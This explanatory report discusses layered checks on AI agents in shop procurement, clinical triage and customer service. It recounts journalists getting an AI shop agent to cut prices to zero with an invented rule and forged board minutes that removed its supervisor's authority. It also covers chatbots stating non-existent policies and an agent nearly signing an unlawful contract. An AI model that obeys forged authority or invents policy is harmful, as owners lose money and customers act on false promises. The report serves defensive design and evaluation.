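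The supervisor denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic says the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model.

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to trick the agent running the shop. The first version in their newsroom had no supervisor. After one journalist cited an invented company rule, the agent cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt, according to the newspaper.

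The newsroom then received the version with a supervisor, which at first rejected requests for lower prices. A journalist forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's approval powers. The shopkeeper passed the news on, the supervisor accepted it, and everything became free again. Both agents had relied on the same false document, as the layers in the Birch example relied on the same old copy. The company could have kept its list of who had authority over the shop in a record that no chat message could change.

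This test was harsher than ordinary business. Nearly 70 people had access to the agent, some of them set out to break it, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers the public. Andon Labs and Anthropic suggested the agent may have lost track of its instructions as the conversation got longer. The models are also old now, so the results are better evidence of how two agents can fail together than of how often current agents do.

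Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at its café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. At its San Francisco shop, Andon Labs itself employs the two workers an agent hired and guarantees their pay, so they will be paid even if the agent makes a bad hiring decision.

Some bad purchases break no rule and look normal. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Andon Labs' café agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Eggs are a normal purchase for a café, and the order would probably pass a check on the supplier and the amount. The baristas recognised the mistake because they knew the kitchen. A company could give the model judge a short description of its premises and equipment, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

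### Clinical triage

Under-triage, or ranking a case as less urgent than it is, can delay treatment that a patient needs within hours. The opposite error, over-triage, wastes staff time and can delay care for other patients. A rule check on the agent's tool call won't catch under-triage, because a call that sets a message to "routine" looks the same whether the patient has a cold or a dangerous infection.

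Published under-triage rates vary widely. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 written cases under 16 test conditions. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

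The answer format may account for part of that 52%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) applied the same test to six leading models and focused on the four cases behind the headline figure. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original instructions and 50% when the models received naturally worded input and answered in their own words. It was 21% when they received the same naturally worded input but had to choose a letter. In every free-text "miss", the model had recommended same-day care, and most of these answers were provisional plans that depended on the patient's next message. A clinic should therefore test its agent in the format the agent will use.

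The type of product may also matter. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a service for doctors tended towards caution.

More recent models did better on a narrower test. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, submitted 50 written cases three times each to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models under-triaged cases in 2.7% to 8.7% of their responses, depending on the model. Four models recognised every emergency, while Kimi 3.0 missed the emergency in 1.3% of its responses to emergency cases and Claude in 6.7%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 52%, because the cases were different and covered only one medical specialty.

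One of the missed cases shows why a keyword rule is not enough. A 58-year-old man with diabetes reported numbness and swelling between the legs and a slight fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that requires rapid surgery. Claude recommended an ordinary appointment that day or the next, and emergency care only if the swelling spread, the fever rose or he developed substantial pain. A rule triggered by the phrase "severe pain" would also have missed him.

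Asking the same model several times might catch some of these errors. In Cai and colleagues' test, 5 of Claude's 75 answers to emergencies were wrong, spread over three cases. If a clinic had run each case three times and kept the most urgent answer, it would have missed at most one of the 25 emergencies. It would have sent nobody to the emergency department unnecessarily, because Claude never recommended emergency care for a case that didn't need it. This calculation uses already known results from a small set of cases, so a clinic would have to test the method on its own messages.

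Real patients are harder to assess than written cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 visits to a Greek hospital. It doesn't report an under-triage rate, but it reports how well the models predicted which patients the doctors would admit. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of those patients, and GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode identified fewer than 25%. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had, so a clinic that checked only the average rating could have concluded that GPT-5 Instant was too cautious.

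Some of the doctors' decisions may also have been wrong, and the records didn't always include vital signs such as blood pressure. Nedos and colleagues suggest that more detailed clinical information could help the models assess severity more accurately.

A triage queue depends on comparisons between patients. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used records from 228,104 children's emergency visits and asked GPT-5-mini which of two children needed care more urgently. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and was more accurate when the difference in urgency was larger.

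Evidence from ordinary medical practice is somewhat more reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. But a correct ranking protects a patient only if someone acts on it, and in one study, 53% of the patients whose cases were ranked as emergencies hadn't visited an emergency department within 48 hours.

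### Why low-ranked cases need sampling

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a clinic receives 2,000 messages a week and its agent marks 200 as urgent. Sixty patients need urgent care. The agent marks messages from 54 of them as urgent and leaves the other 6 among the 1,800 routine messages.

If a nurse has to approve every urgent ranking, she will correct many of the 146 unnecessary ones but find none of the 6 missed patients. If she has to approve every routine ranking too, she will read all 2,000 messages, and the agent will save her little time. Prior approval still makes sense when the agent is about to move a message down from its existing position. But a new message has no earlier position, so nothing triggers a review if the agent ranks it too low.

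The nurse can instead read a sample of the routine messages on the day they arrive. If she reads 180 a week at random, each missed patient has a 10% chance of being among them. Her chance of finding at least one of the 6 is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), and on average she will find 0.6 a week. A random sample is therefore a poor way to protect missed patients, although it is a good way to learn how often the agent fails.

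She will probably find more missed patients by choosing messages with a reason for doubt, such as a missing answer, a second message from the same patient or disagreement between two models. If 120 such messages contain half of the missed patients, she will find 3 a week. She should still draw the other 60 at random from the whole routine group, because the agent may also miss patients in ways nobody has thought to look for.

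The clinic can estimate the total from the random part. Over ten weeks, the nurse reads 600 of the 18,000 routine messages. If she finds 2 urgent ones, the estimate is 60 missed patients, since each message in the sample represents 30. With only 2 cases, the 95% range runs from about 7 to 217. The clinic can also gather evidence with less effort by checking which patients with routine messages went to hospital within the next two days.

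Fixed rules are useful here if they can only raise a message's ranking. A message that mentions chest pain could always go to a nurse, and any routine message that has waited for six hours could move up. When such a rule is wrong, it creates extra work, but it can't mark an urgent case as routine.

**Security alerts.** Random sampling works much less well when real cases are extremely rare. In the security operations centre cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, about 0.01% of alerts corresponded to successful attacks. Suppose an agent there handles 40,000 alerts a day, of which 4 come from successful attacks, and it wrongly closes one of those 4. If analysts recheck 400 of the closed alerts at random, they have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the agent made one such mistake every day, it would take them about 100 days on average to find one.

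The security team can plant alerts from simulated attacks and count how many the agent closes. If it closes 8 of 100, the estimated miss rate is 8%, at least for attacks similar to those in the test.

### Promises to customers

A chatbot can cause harm by giving a wrong answer, even when it uses no tools, as the Air Canada case of 2024 shows. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

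In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's incorrect answer as a negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. A general warning that the agent can make mistakes may therefore offer a company little protection.

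The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and a case about a different chatbot can end differently. In a case reported in January 2026, a user sued a Chinese AI company after its chatbot gave wrong information about a university and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim and held that the chatbot's offer was not a statement of the company's intentions. A shop's refund agent seems closer to Air Canada's chatbot, which was explaining the airline's own tickets, than to a general assistant discussing someone else's university.

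A company can lose money over an agent's false statement even if nobody sues. In April 2025, an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told a customer that the software kept logging him out because of a new policy, which did not exist. Before the company apologised, other customers read about it online and some announced they were cancelling their subscriptions.

Anthropic reports that Claudius and its supervisor, without paying for anything, nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions to be delivered months later. They were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered a colleague a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

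### Checking words and checking refunds

The same layers have much less precise information to work with when they check a sentence than when they check a refund.

| Layer | Refund | Statement in a message |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The company can withhold the refund tool | The agent has to be able to reply |
| Rule check | Tests the amount, the order and the refund terms | Can compare amounts and dates with the records, but can't judge most wording |
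| Model judge | Checks what the customer asked for and agreed to | Can compare the reply with the policy before the customer sees it |
| Anomaly detection | Finds repeated or unusually large refunds | May find a sudden rise in a topic or in complaints |
| Human review | Practical above a set amount | Too slow for most chats, but possible for unusual offers |
| Response | Cancel the payment or ask for it back | Send a correction, and possibly honour the promise |

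A refund check can also act too late. Suppose an agent tells a customer, "You'll have your £180 back by Friday," and only then calls the refund tool. The rule check finds that the ticket is non-refundable and blocks the refund, but the customer already has a written promise. The software should make the agent check eligibility first and hold any reply that mentions a refund until the check has succeeded.

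The company can treat sending a message as a tool call. A rule on that call could require every amount in a reply to match a number that the booking system returned during the conversation. For common questions, such as those about bereavement fares, the agent could choose an approved paragraph and let the software insert it unchanged. The agent might still choose the wrong paragraph, but it couldn't invent a 90-day application period.

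Free text will still need a judge in some cases. Checking every reply would be slow, as tasks took more than five times as long with a system that did this. The company could limit the judge to replies that mention money, deadlines or entitlement. If these make up 12% of 50,000 replies a month, the judge reads 6,000. Suppose 2% of those are wrong and the judge catches 70% of them. It would miss 36 wrong replies a month, or more if it reads the same outdated policy page as the agent.

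An outdated page is especially damaging because the agent will repeat it to everyone who asks. If Air Canada's chatbot had given the same answer to 300 travellers who each lost C$650.88, the claims would have come to about C$195,000. When staff find a false statement, they should search all earlier conversations for it so they can contact customers who may be relying on it, preferably before those customers buy a ticket.

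Complaints won't reveal all of these errors. A customer who is quoted too high a fee may pay it without complaining. Staff can find such cases by comparing a sample of conversations with the policy in force at the time.

### The three settings compared

The ratings below are judgements, because the studies use different tasks and measures and can't be combined into one score.

| Setting | Main harm | Strongest layer | Weakest layer | Remaining risk |
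|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Money goes to the wrong supplier or buys the wrong goods | Rule checks against live records at the moment of dispatch | Human approval based on the same records as the other layers | A wrong record that nobody has corrected, or an unsuitable order that looks normal |
| Triage | An urgent case waits too long | Prompt human checks of low-ranked cases, both suspicious and random | Rule checks on tool calls, since a wrong ranking is a valid call | A rare emergency with unusual symptoms |
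| Customer service | The company pays money it doesn't owe, or a customer relies on a false promise | Rule checks for refunds; approved wording for common answers | Human approval, which is too slow for most replies | A false statement in free text that the customer believes and never questions |
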